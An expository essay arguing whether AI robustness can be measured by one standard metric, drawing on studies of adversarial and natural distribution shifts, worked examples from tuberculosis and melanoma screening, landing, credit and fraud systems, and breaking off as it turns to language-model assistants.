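The simplest way to stop companies from choosing their own robustness metric would be to require the same one for every AI system. A hospital could then compare two X-ray classifiers the way car buyers compare fuel consumption. The fuel comparison is useful because every car goes through the same official test, even though few people drive the way the test prescribes.

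A common metric would also save money. An assessor could build the test once and run it on hundreds of products, and a small provider wouldn't need a specialist to design and defend its own test. A public buyer could also set a minimum score, such as 80%, in a tender, and a losing bidder could check whether the winner had met it.

A single compulsory metric would also leave less room for manipulation. Suppose a weak product has a one in five chance of passing any given test, and its provider can pick from ten independent tests after seeing the results. The chance of passing at least one is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. With one compulsory test, it stays at 20%. *When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026) describes a similar problem with programs that fill in missing facts in databases. The usual metrics often rank these programs differently, which makes selective reporting possible.

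One metric would be enough, without measuring everything, if systems that withstand one kind of change usually withstood the others, just as pupils who do well in one exam tend to do well in the next.

### Two classifiers and four rules

Consider two invented image classifiers, tested on the same pictures.

| Classifier | Clean images | With noise | Blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 85% | 55% |
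| B | 85% | 78% | 70% |

If the rule requires at least 80% accuracy under noise, only A passes. If it allows a loss of at most 8 points under noise, only B passes, because A loses 10 points and B loses 7. Mean accuracy over the two corruptions is 70% for A and 74% for B, so only B passes a threshold of 72%. If the mean also includes the clean images, A leads by 78.3% to 77.7%.

The better system for a clinic depends on its images. A clinic with a noisy but steady scanner gets more correct answers from A, and one whose images are blurred because patients move gets more from B. The mean over the two corruptions favours B only because it weights noise and blur equally. A weighted mean favours A when noise gets more than about 68% of the weight.

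These numbers show that metrics can conflict, but not how often they do in real systems.

### Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained image classifiers against one kind of attack and tested them against others. They used three kinds on CIFAR-10. A spread-out attack may change every pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. A concentrated attack may change any of the values, but the changes can add up to no more than it takes to turn seven values from black to white. A rotation attack may turn the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. They tested each classifier on 1,000 images and reported its average accuracy over two attacks and its accuracy when the attacker picks the more damaging of the two for each image.

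| Classifier trained against | Attacks in the test | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the attacker picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread-out | Spread-out, concentrated | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| Concentrated | Spread-out, concentrated | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| Both | Spread-out, concentrated | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Spread-out | Spread-out, rotation | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotation | Spread-out, rotation | 41.3% | 0.0% |
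| Both | Spread-out, rotation | 72.4% | 65.7% |

The classifier trained against spread-out attacks gets 71.0% of images right under those attacks alone. A buyer who saw only this figure would not know about the 8.7%. Robustness did carry over in one direction, as the classifier trained against concentrated attacks still got 53.4% right under spread-out ones.

Training against both attacks helped a lot. For spread-out and concentrated attacks, it gave 61.1% accuracy, compared with the 66.2% that would have been possible if defending against one didn't conflict with defending against the other. But combining a smaller rotation with weaker noise in the same image lowered the accuracy of the last classifier in the table from 65.7% to 56.0%, so a good result against each attack separately didn't ensure an equally good result against the two combined.

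Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label but are reliable together. A classifier should rely on the weak features if the attacker can change one value a lot, because that is enough to reverse the strong feature. If the attacker can instead change every value a little, they can reverse the correlation in all the weak features, so the classifier should rely on the strong one. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Real pictures are much less tidy, and results from the classifiers trained against both attacks suggest that the conflict is only partial for them.

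These are all deliberate attacks. Taori and colleagues, whose 2020 paper introduced effective robustness, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions to find out whether artificial tests predict performance on new photographs. One of their natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that a team including some of the same researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. Across 78 ordinary classifiers, accuracy on the old photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. The fit was nearly as close for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

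This is the best evidence for a single metric, which would be plain accuracy. A buyer can mostly rely on two ordinary classifiers' accuracy on the old photographs to predict which will label more new ones correctly.

Artificial tests don't reliably predict which classifiers will do better on natural shifts than their accuracy suggests. Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness, the distance above the trend, for classifiers with special training or extra data. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and blur, predicted effective robustness on new photographs better than the average over many corruptions did, but no artificial test was a consistent predictor across all the natural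 shifts.

On video, the case for training classifiers against attacks depends on the metric. Taori and colleagues scored each classifier on the frame where it did worst in a short stretch of video. Classifiers trained against attacks lay above the trend by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other, so effective robustness would favour this training. Accuracy on the frames themselves would not, because classifiers built on ResNet-50, a common design, were less accurate with this training than without it, by 8.5 points on one collection and 0.7 on the other.

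All of these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, but newer networks trained on far more pictures can also be similar in one kind of robustness and differ widely in another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares four versions of CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, that share a design but not their training data. Their failure rates were 6.3% to 9.5% on the artistic images of ImageNet-R, a common test, and differed by at most 5 points under the mildest corruptions. Under the strongest corruptions, the rates ranged from 29.6% to 51.6%, a difference that testing only on ImageNet-R would have missed.

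How adversarial robustness relates to other measures of performance can also depend on the perturbation budget. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares vision models' robust accuracy at three attack budgets with their scores on other benchmarks, including several that measure how closely a model resembles human vision. The correlations varied widely between benchmarks, and some changed considerably as the budget grew. Scores on benchmarks that compare a model's behaviour with people's often correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the medium and large budgets. Earlier researchers had found that training against attacks can make a classifier perform worse under distribution shift, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports counterexamples at smaller budgets.

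Other recent results suggest that robustness metrics tend to agree. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually stronger image changes, again finds that accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on changed ones rise together. Larger models lost less accuracy, but this seems to be because they are more accurate in general, since in one family, at equal accuracy on ordinary images, the larger models did slightly worse on the changed ones (a correlation of −0.36). In *Generalist++* (2025), a method of training against attacks also did better than rival methods on corruptions absent from training, but the comparison covers only networks trained against attacks.

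*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calculates one score from a network's use of coarse and fine patterns in images, and finds that the score correlates with mean corruption error and with errors under two standard attacks, noise and blur. Such a score could help a researcher choose which networks to study. It is less useful for certification, because a certificate concerns one product, which may be an exception to the correlation.

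*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) evaluates robustness to image corruption and to adversarial attack separately. It tests medical image classifiers both on corrupted images and under AutoAttack, because a feature that an attacker can easily alter may still survive blur or image compression.

### Average and worst-group results on tabular data

Images may be a special case. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) studied tabular data about people, such as their income or health. They trained 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, in more than 340,000 configurations, and divided the people in each dataset into four groups, usually by race and sex.

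Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87, partly because the worst group also counts toward overall accuracy. A developer who picks the configuration with the best overall accuracy will still usually get good worst-group accuracy.

Accuracy and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst-predicted share of cases, did not agree. The loss usually depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether it is right. Suppose one model is right in 95% of cases and always 99% confident. With the common logarithmic loss, its loss on the worst 5% is $-\ln(0.01)\approx4.6$. A second model only guesses, giving every case a probability of 50%. Its loss is $-\ln(0.5)\approx0.69$ on every case, so its CVaR is far better.

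Gardner and colleagues found this kind of conflict mostly in neural networks trained specifically for robustness. When they chose such networks by CVaR instead of accuracy, worst-group accuracy often fell significantly. Models made of many decision trees did well on both metrics, whichever one the researchers used to choose them. A regulator who tested a single metric for all systems on tree models could conclude that it works, and then find that using it to choose neural networks gives poor results.

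### Combining several metrics into one score

If no single test can replace the others, a regulator could run several and combine the results into one score. This would keep the convenience of a single number, but someone would have to decide how to add up results that measure different things.

Units are the most obvious difficulty. Suppose the smallest successful attack averages 6 steps of pixel value on classifier A and 3 on classifier B, and their mean accuracies under corruption are 70% and 74%. If a regulator adds the two figures for each classifier, B scores higher (77 to 76) when accuracy is expressed as a percentage, but A scores higher (6.70 to 3.74) when it is expressed as a fraction.

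A common remedy is to rescale each metric so that the worst product gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add the results. The total then depends on which other products are in the comparison. Next to a third product with 50% accuracy and 5 steps, A scores 1.83 and B scores 1. If the third product has 72% accuracy and 30 steps, A scores 0.11 and B still scores 1. A company could therefore lose its certification because a competitor entered the market. Fixed reference values would prevent this, but the regulator would have to choose them.

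Another way round the problem of units is to ignore the scores and count how often each model beats the others. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tests as voters and models as candidates, and apply Arrow's theorem, a classic result about elections. With at least three tests and three models, no method that uses only the rankings can always meet three conditions:

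- No single test decides every comparison.
- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two models does not depend on which other models take part.

Counting wins violates the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tests rank three models.

| Number of tests | Ranking of three models | Ranking after a fourth joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
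| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie, with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. After model 4 is added, model 2 leads with 19 wins out of 27, while model 1 has 16 (the paper has 17, which doesn't affect the order). The tie is broken even though the order of models 1, 2 and 3 on each test hasn't changed.

A certificate with a fixed threshold on a fixed average avoids this problem, because it doesn't rank products against each other. But the average still needs weights, and these can decide the result. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (Bisht and Agarwal, 2026) compared six ways of predicting how a drug changes the activity of a cell's genes. It tested them on drugs whose chemical skeletons were absent from training, which is a severe distribution shift. Its two metrics averaged the same squared errors with different weights. One gave more weight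 to genes whose activity varies little, and the other to genes that the particular drug affects.

A simple linear model came first under one weighting and fifth under the other, where it lost to two neural networks. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about +0.2, so they are nearly unrelated rather than almost reversed, as Bisht and Agarwal describe them. The differences in error were small, about 3% between first and fifth place under the second weighting. Even so, a rule that rewards the best model would have chosen a different model under each weighting.

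To measure how much such choices matter in practice, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct labels in a test with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that test without changing their expected order. If 60% of the labels in the blur test for classifiers A and B were random, B's lead there would shrink from 15 points to 6. A would then have the higher average, because it leads by 7 points under noise.

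Researchers looked for the mixture of random labels that most changed the final ranking in each of seven benchmarks that average scores across tests. The more the tests within a benchmark disagreed about the models, the more its final ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. In OpenLLM, a leaderboard for language models that combined six varied tests, 54% of model pairs could swap places. In SuperGLUE, whose tests are more alike, 12% could. These are worst cases, and ordinary disputes about weights would change the rankings less. The benchmarks also measure general ability rather than robustness.

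The pattern was weaker, with a correlation of 0.61, in eleven benchmarks that count wins. One of them measures the robustness of language models. In more than half of the eleven, adding weaker models could move a leading model by at least half the length of the ranking.

This matters for robustness because evaluators combine tests to measure different things. When the tests are very different, the composite score depends heavily on their weights. Very similar tests give a stable composite, but it adds little to any one of them. There is no agreed way to set the weights. Gul and Bhat compared seven methods of combining metrics and preferred one that scores a model by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average, but they gave every metric the same weight because their field has no accepted alternative. They add that the metrics are not equally important in every application.

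An average can also hide a near-total failure. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier for handwritten digits to resist one type of attack. Its accuracy averaged 46.7% over three types, but fell to 0.4% when the attacker could choose among them. To prevent this, a regulator can sensibly require a minimum result on every test, but that rule replaces the composite score with a list of thresholds.

### One number, one metric per class or one format

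Calls for a "standard metric" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

A single number is unlikely to measure robustness well for all systems. Even image classifiers with the same design can perform almost equally under one change to their inputs and very differently under another. Finding one test for both an X-ray classifier and a program that assesses loan applications would be harder still, because a test that blurs images can't be applied to loan data. Plain accuracy comes closest to a universal metric, but it leaves out the cases in which a system does much worse than its accuracy suggests.

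One metric for each class of system is more realistic, and researchers already work this way. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test against attacks. For other distribution shifts, it has seven separate test sets, each for a different situation in which classifiers tend to fail. So even for image classifiers, the toolkit has no single number that covers both attacks and other shifts.

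How well this works depends on how narrow the class is. "Image classifiers" is too broad, since it includes both A and B and both of their clinics. "Pneumonia classifiers for adult chest X-rays from fixed hospital scanners" might be narrow enough, because the buyers face similar changes and similar consequences from errors. But narrower classes mean more metrics to maintain, which reduces the savings from sharing a metric.

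A class metric also needs to be replaced regularly. ImageNet-C was for years the usual test of robustness to corruptions, but *LAION-C* (2025) argues that it no longer tests networks trained on images from across the web on anything new, because those images already contain the same kinds of damage. It proposes six new types of corruption, though later networks may learn these too. A law that named ImageNet-C in 2019 would now require a test that is much less informative about robustness than it was then.

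A shared reporting format is the most modest proposal, and none of these experiments is evidence against it. Every provider would state the performance measure, perturbations, budgets, search method, aggregation rule and test data, and give the result for each condition separately. The small table for A and B is a report of this kind. Readers can apply any of the four rules to it, and a clinic with blurry pictures can ignore the noise column.

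The format would lose some of the comparability of a single metric, because two reports can be compared only where the providers ran the same tests. It also sets no minimum difficulty for those tests, so a provider could fill in every field honestly after testing with mild blur, a weak attack and X-rays from its own hospitals.

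## Matching the metric to the system, the domain and the use

To judge whether a provider's tests are suitable, a buyer or assessor has to start with how people will use the system, because that determines which changes it will encounter and how much harm each error does.

### A selection procedure

A provider can choose a robustness metric in seven steps. Software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays is a good example because researchers and the World Health Organization (WHO) have published figures for several of the steps.

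1. Describe the intended use. Suppose a mobile clinic X-rays everyone in a village, and the software gives each X-ray a score. People whose score is above a cut-off then have a laboratory test. The software decides who gets tested and leaves the diagnosis to the laboratory.
2. Work out what each kind of error costs. A missed case goes untreated and can infect others, while a false alarm costs one laboratory test. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, the WHO's target for such tools is a sensitivity (another name for recall) of at least 90%. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the software clears, need only be 70%.
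3. List the plausible perturbations, preferably from experience. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* describes two versions of one product in South Africa and Lesotho. Both did worse on older people and on people who had had tuberculosis before, and results varied between X-ray machines. All three differences belong in the test.
4. Ask whether anyone gains from an error and can alter the input. Hardly anyone in the village does. But an applicant who needs a clear X-ray for a visa might, so if applicants send in their own image files, the test should include attacks.
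5. Choose the performance measure. The costs in step 2 call for sensitivity and specificity, reported separately, at a cut-off that the tester fixes before seeing the results. In *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021), researchers chose a cut-off in advance that favoured sensitivity. Their software had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, while radiologists based in India averaged 75% and 84%.
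6. Choose the aggregation rule. A mobile clinic has one X-ray machine, and good results on other machines don't help its patients. The lowest sensitivity across machines and age groups is therefore more useful than the average.
7. Set the acceptance threshold. One option is to require the WHO's figures in every group. The software from 2021 would have failed by two points on sensitivity, although it found many more of the sick than the radiologists did. Someone has to decide whether to compare software with a target or with the doctors who are available.

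The cut-off in step 5 is a product setting, while the acceptance threshold in step 7 is a requirement for the test result. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* explains that the WHO recommends studies to find the right cut-off for each population and context, and *Beyond overall accuracy* notes that WHO guidance gives no universal value. A test at a factory setting that no clinic will use could fail a good product or pass a bad one, so the tester should adjust the cut-off before the test begins, as a clinic would, using separate data.

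### Use case, data and model

According to Tamponi and colleagues, a robustness test depends on the use case, the data and the model. The use case covers the domain, the task and where the system is used. A shop may accept false alarms from an anti-theft camera system as long as the system catches most shoplifters. Self-driving cars need protection against attacks, but a model that helps an epidemiologist forecast the spread of a virus may not.

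The data determine what form a perturbation can take, such as blur in an image or a typo in a text. Tamponi and colleagues report that a model trained against attacks on poor-quality data can look more robust than it is if the tester uses a weak attack. Some model designs also have known weaknesses. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network, can improve accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack.

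Tamponi and colleagues compare the kidney cancer and tuberculosis studies to show how much these drivers can change a test. Both research groups reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The kidney study is *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022). Its classifier sorts kidney cancers that doctors have already found into three subtypes, although Tamponi and colleagues describe the task as detecting cancer. The researchers trained it on slides from 897 patients in a public collection and tested it on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. It did well on this new source of data, with an AUROC of 0.960. Projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps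 towards an error, lowered the AUROC to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429 at three increasing strengths. At the highest of these, the classifier did worse than guessing, yet people noticed the added noise only at more than 100 times that strength.

The result also depends on what the attacker can access. On 450 sections of the slides, the strongest version of this attack succeeded 50% of the time using the network's internal parameters, while an attack that used only the outputs succeeded 24% of the time. A hospital that keeps the model's parameters secret could give more weight to the 24% figure, although an attacker might still find a better method. A transformer, a newer type of network, did much better in the same study and kept an AUROC of 0.827 at the highest attack strength, but *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* cites later attacks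 that work on transformers.

*Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray* (Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul, 2018) tested for a change of population instead. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out X-rays from the Shenzhen hospital that supplied its training data, and 0.71 on 112,120 American X-rays. The Shenzhen test set contained only about 66 images, so the 0.85 could be off by almost 0.1 in either direction.

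The American X-rays also had no labels for tuberculosis. Their labels only separated normal X-rays from those showing any of 14 abnormalities, such as a hernia or an enlarged heart. The researchers had therefore changed the task as well as the population, and a classifier that correctly ignored a hernia would have scored lower. The fall to 0.71 shows that the classifier can't serve as a general detector of chest abnormalities. To measure how well it detects tuberculosis in American patients, testers would need American X-rays that include confirmed cases.

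### Which errors matter

Even with the right test data, someone has to decide how bad each error is. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* for software that looks for melanoma in pictures of moles. They describe four choices that are partly technical and partly value judgements: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting thresholds. Their paper is about accuracy, but the argument also applies to robustness because every robustness metric contains a performance measure.

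The makers of one melanoma-detection app claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that calls every mole benign could score about as well. The table compares such a program with two real detectors, assuming that 20 of 10,000 moles are melanomas. The last two columns show the total harm from all errors, measured in false alarms, if missing one melanoma is as bad as 100 or 500 false alarms.

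| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Harm at 100 | Harm at 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "benign" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Selective detector | 15 of 20 | 200 | 98.0% | 700 | 2,700 |
| Cautious detector | 18 of 20 | 998 | 90.0% | 1,198 | 1,998 |

Accuracy ranks the useless program first. If a missed melanoma counts as much as 100 or 500 false alarms, both detectors beat it, but the selective one is better at 100 and the cautious one at 500. The order changes at 266 because the cautious detector finds three more melanomas but raises 798 more false alarms. Medical evidence can show how often a missed melanoma kills and how much a needless examination costs, but not how many needless examinations are worth one life. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some philosophers reject any such exchange rate.

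The second choice is how to balance several metrics. A popular way to combine precision and recall is the F-score, in which a parameter $\beta$ sets how much recall counts:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In the example, the selective detector has the higher F-score until $\beta$ reaches about 14. Few people would guess that this value corresponds to counting one missed melanoma as 266 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see an advantage in reporting precision and recall separately. But whoever sets a threshold for each must still judge how much a missed melanoma matters relative to a false alarm.

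The third choice is how to measure the metrics. If the test set has only 20 melanomas and the system finds 18, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the tester also splits the data by sex, age and skin colour, some groups will contain no melanomas. If pictures from the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the measured performance will be too high. Keeping each patient's pictures together avoids this, but makes it harder to balance the test set in other ways, such as by type of camera.

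The right threshold depends on the software's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. Software that replaces these checks should do better than the dermatologists, while software that only helps family doctors with other patients could be useful even if it does less well. "Better than the dermatologists" is also ambiguous, because it could mean better than the average dermatologist or better than the best one.

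### Metrics Reloaded as a worked method

The most detailed method for choosing a performance metric comes from medical imaging. In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) brought together 73 experts, who agreed on recommendations through repeated surveys and workshops. The field needed such a method. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) report in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* that more than half of the field's competitions between 2018 and 2022 had no stated reason for their choice of metric, and for a quarter the only stated reason was that the metric was common. Three competitions based their rankings on two metrics that were identical except for their names.

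The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of the task's properties that affect the choice of metric. It starts with the type of task: labelling a whole image, finding objects, marking which pixels belong to a structure, or marking each object separately. The user also records whether some errors are worse than others, how large the structures are, how common each class is, and whether the algorithm gives a probability or only a label.

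A flowchart then leads from the answers to a set of metrics. Two tasks can need different metrics even if they could use the same network. Software that outlines tumours for radiotherapy needs exact edges, so the flowchart leads to a metric that compares outlines. Software that marks cells to track their movement mainly needs to locate their centres correctly. In the last step, the user gets advice on applying the metrics, such as how to average results when some patients have many images and others have one.

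For melanoma, where errors differ in severity, the flowchart would lead to a metric called expected cost. This is the harm in the table divided by the number of moles. If $\pi$ is the share of moles that are melanomas, and $c_m$ and $c_f$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, then

$$EC=\pi\,c_m\,(1-\text{sensitivity})+(1-\pi)\,c_f\,(1-\text{specificity})$$

For the selective detector, with $\pi=0.002$, $c_m=100$ and $c_f=1$, this gives $0.05+0.02=0.07$ per mole, or 700 for 10,000 moles. The tester can set $\pi$ to its value in the population that will use the software, even if the test set contains far more melanomas. This also helps in measuring robustness, because it separates a real decline in the detector's performance from a change in the mix of patients.

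Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend a metric called net benefit, which shows whether using the software does more good than harm. If a missed melanoma counted as only 50 false alarms, the cautious detector would cause harm equal to 1,098 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for examining nobody. Not using the detector would then be better, even though it finds 90% of melanomas.

Maier-Hein and colleagues advise against relying on any single metric. For classifiers, they always recommend adding one that covers many cut-offs, such as the AUROC, and sometimes one for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. More than 75% of the experts supported each part of the flowchart. That agreement is a sign of careful work but doesn't prove the metrics are right, and Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a list of correct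 answers to check them against.

The method leaves most questions about robustness unanswered. Maier-Hein and colleagues say that it mainly covers the correctness of predictions on a set of test cases, and they treat robustness, for example across hospitals and scanners, as a separate aspect. The fingerprint therefore helps with steps 1, 2 and 5 of the selection procedure, but it doesn't help a tester decide which scanners to include, how much blur to add or whether to expect an attacker. Reinke and colleagues plan to extend it to other imaging tasks and to surgery, but don't mention robustness in their plans.

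Maier-Hein and colleagues also insist that an algorithm's design should not affect the choice of metric, which seems to conflict with Tamponi and colleagues, whose third driver is the model. Both can be right about different parts of a robustness metric. The model can affect how a tester searches for errors, since an attack that follows gradients works on a neural network but not on an ordinary decision tree. The performance measure and the threshold should stay the same for both types of model, or a provider could lower the requirements by switching models.

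### Four contrasting systems

The same steps lead to very different metrics outside medicine. One example is a camera system that helps an aircraft land by finding the runway and calculating the aircraft's position from it. Engineers usually limit such a system to an operating domain, a written list of the conditions in which it may be used. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives one for runway detection: the runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, the aircraft is within a defined approach cone for exactly one runway, and it is daylight without fog or other bad weather.

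With such a list, a tester can sample positions throughout the cone, especially near its edges. Leaving out fog is fair only if the aircraft won't use the system in fog. The paper's domain definition also reflects the limits of the software that generates the test images. That is reasonable for research, but a certificate would need a domain based on real landings.

Position error in metres isn't enough to measure the performance of a vision-based landing system. The aircraft combines the camera's position estimate with those of other sensors and gives more weight to estimates with a smaller stated uncertainty. If the camera's stated uncertainty is too small, it can make the combined estimate less accurate, which is why *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) treats well-calibrated uncertainty as a requirement for the system to function. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance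 of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) also measures sharpness, meaning how narrow the stated uncertainty is, because a system could otherwise look well calibrated by stating a wide uncertainty for every position.

That system also checks its own output in flight, using a method borrowed from satellite navigation. It locates more points on the runway than it needs to calculate the position, so it can reject the result if the points are inconsistent. This check adds two metrics, the share of dangerous errors it catches and the share of good results it wrongly rejects.

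In satellite navigation, a protection level is a distance, calculated during the flight, that the true position error should exceed only with a tiny stated probability. If the protection level is larger than the manoeuvre allows, the crew must not rely on the position. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) applies the idea to cameras. The natural aggregation rule is then a limit on the probability of a large error without a warning. Testing alone can't confirm a very low limit, since confirming one in 10 million would take about 30 million landings without such an error.

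A credit-scoring model, which estimates from tabular data whether an applicant will repay a loan, mostly faces slower changes, such as a recession or a new group of customers. The most relevant test uses loans made after the training data ended, preferably including a bad year. It should measure calibration, because the lender uses the predicted probability of default to set interest rates. It should also measure the expected cost of bad loans and of wrongly refused customers. The second cost is hard to measure, since the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

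The lender should also check each group of applicants separately. Gardner and colleagues found that overall and worst-group accuracy are usually correlated on tabular data, but a lender that wrongly refuses 5% of all creditworthy applicants could still be refusing 4% of those in a large group and 14% of those in a small one. A tester could measure how many decisions flip after small changes to the form, such as rounding an income. If applicants try to raise their scores, the perturbation budget should be measured in money or effort, because they can easily move a few payments between accounts but can't change their age.

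Fraudsters try again when a card-payment filter blocks them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that in fraud detection, as in melanoma detection, cases are rare and one kind of error does more harm than the other, so plain accuracy is a poor measure here too. A better measure is the share of fraud, by value, that the filter stops while blocking no more than, say, one in 1,000 genuine payments.

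The tester should train the filter on data up to one month and test it on each of the following months, to see how quickly its performance declines as criminals change their methods. The test also needs people or programs that try to get past the filter. If one fraudulent payment in 20 gets through, a criminal who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success ($1-0.95^{50}$). The attack success rate should therefore count whole campaigns as well as single payments. For spam, the number of changed words is a poor budget because a spammer can rewrite the whole message as long as the reader still clicks the link.

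Reinforcement learning trains a control system by trial and error with a numerical reward. The system's errors can change the inputs it receives next, whereas a classifier's error on one picture doesn't change the next picture. If the controller of a delivery drone tilts too far, for example, the drone drifts and the controller may face a situation that didn't occur in training, so the tester has to score whole flights.

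The plausible perturbations for the drone include heavier parcels, gusts of wind, worn motors and delayed sensor readings, singly and together. Average reward, the usual performance measure, can mislead because a fast controller that crashes on 2% of flights may get a higher average reward than a slower one that crashes on 0.1%. It is better to report the crash rate separately, for the worst combination of load and wind that the operator allows. Tamponi and colleagues mention OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, as a benchmark for reinforcement learning, but a good score there would be little evidence of how well a drone carries parcels in the wind.

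### Average, worst group or worst case

An average is suitable when errors do similar harm wherever they fall, each condition appears in the test about as often as in use, and nobody is trying to cause errors. Software that reads addresses for a postal service may meet all three criteria. A few more misread envelopes in one town are only a nuisance, and the postal service knows roughly how much mail is handwritten, so the test can include a similar share.

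Worst-group results are better when failures can concentrate on people who have no alternative, such as the patients of one clinic or the smaller group of loan applicants. They also suit a provider that sells to many buyers whose conditions differ, because each buyer is in effect one group. But the lowest of many results is partly due to bad luck. If a classifier is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups and the tester has 100 cases from each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 84%. The threshold has to allow for this, or the test needs more cases per group.

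A worst-case measure fits when an attacker can choose the input and a single success does serious harm. The attack budget must then reflect what the attacker can do in practice, because almost every system fails if the attacker may change anything. If one failure would be a disaster but nobody is trying to cause it, as when an aircraft lands, a limit on the probability of failure is more useful. A combination of shadows that causes a failure but occurs only once in a billion landings shouldn't rule out a system that is safer than the alternatives.

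Some systems need more than one of these rules. A bank could judge its fraud filter by average losses in ordinary months and use a worst-case test for the largest transfers, where one successful fraud would be very expensive.

### Does context excuse every choice?

If the right metric depends on the context, a provider might defend any metric by describing the context to suit it. The selection procedure would then only help providers make weak choices look justified.

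Suppose the maker of a melanoma app for the general public proposes to claim that blurring the pictures lowers accuracy by no more than 2 points. The program that always answers "benign" would meet this claim, since its accuracy is 99.8% both before and after blurring. Step 5 of the procedure rules out this metric because accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, while step 2 established that a miss is much worse. To keep the metric, the company would have to claim in writing that the two errors do equal harm, which any dermatologist could contradict.

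The example also suggests running a useless program through any proposed test as a quick check. If the program passes, the metric or the threshold has to change.

This procedure still leaves a lot of choice. One company could weight a missed melanoma as 100 false alarms and another as 500, and both could find doctors to support them. Of the detectors in the table, the first company would sell the selective one and the second would sell the cautious one. But the procedure requires each company to state its weight, so patients, doctors and assessors can debate it.

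## Metrics for language models and agents

An X-ray classifier gives one of two labels, and a tester who knows the diagnosis can mark each answer right or wrong. Suppose the hospital also buys an assistant built on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The assistant answers patients' questions, reads the clinic's email and books appointments. Its provider can follow the same steps to choose a metric, but most metrics for classifiers don't suit the assistant.

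A question about ibuprofen has many good answers, so a tester can't compare the assistant's reply with a stored label. A person or, more often, another language model has to judge the reply, and both make errors. The assistant also generates its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, whereas most classifiers always give the same picture the same label.

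Perturbation budgets are also a problem, because there is no natural distance between prompts. A budget of three changed words would allow adding "not" to a question, which can reverse its meaning and require a different answer, but would exclude a complete rewording that keeps the meaning.

As with the X-ray classifier, the model is only one part of the product. The provider may add standing instructions, filters that block suspicious prompts, and tools such as a calendar, so two hospitals can use the same model and have assistants that differ greatly in robustness.

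### Stability under rewording

Patients phrase the same question in many ways, and a good assistant should answer every version equally well. A tester can check this by writing several versions of each question and comparing the answers.

| Version of the questions | Assistant A, correct | Assistant B, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
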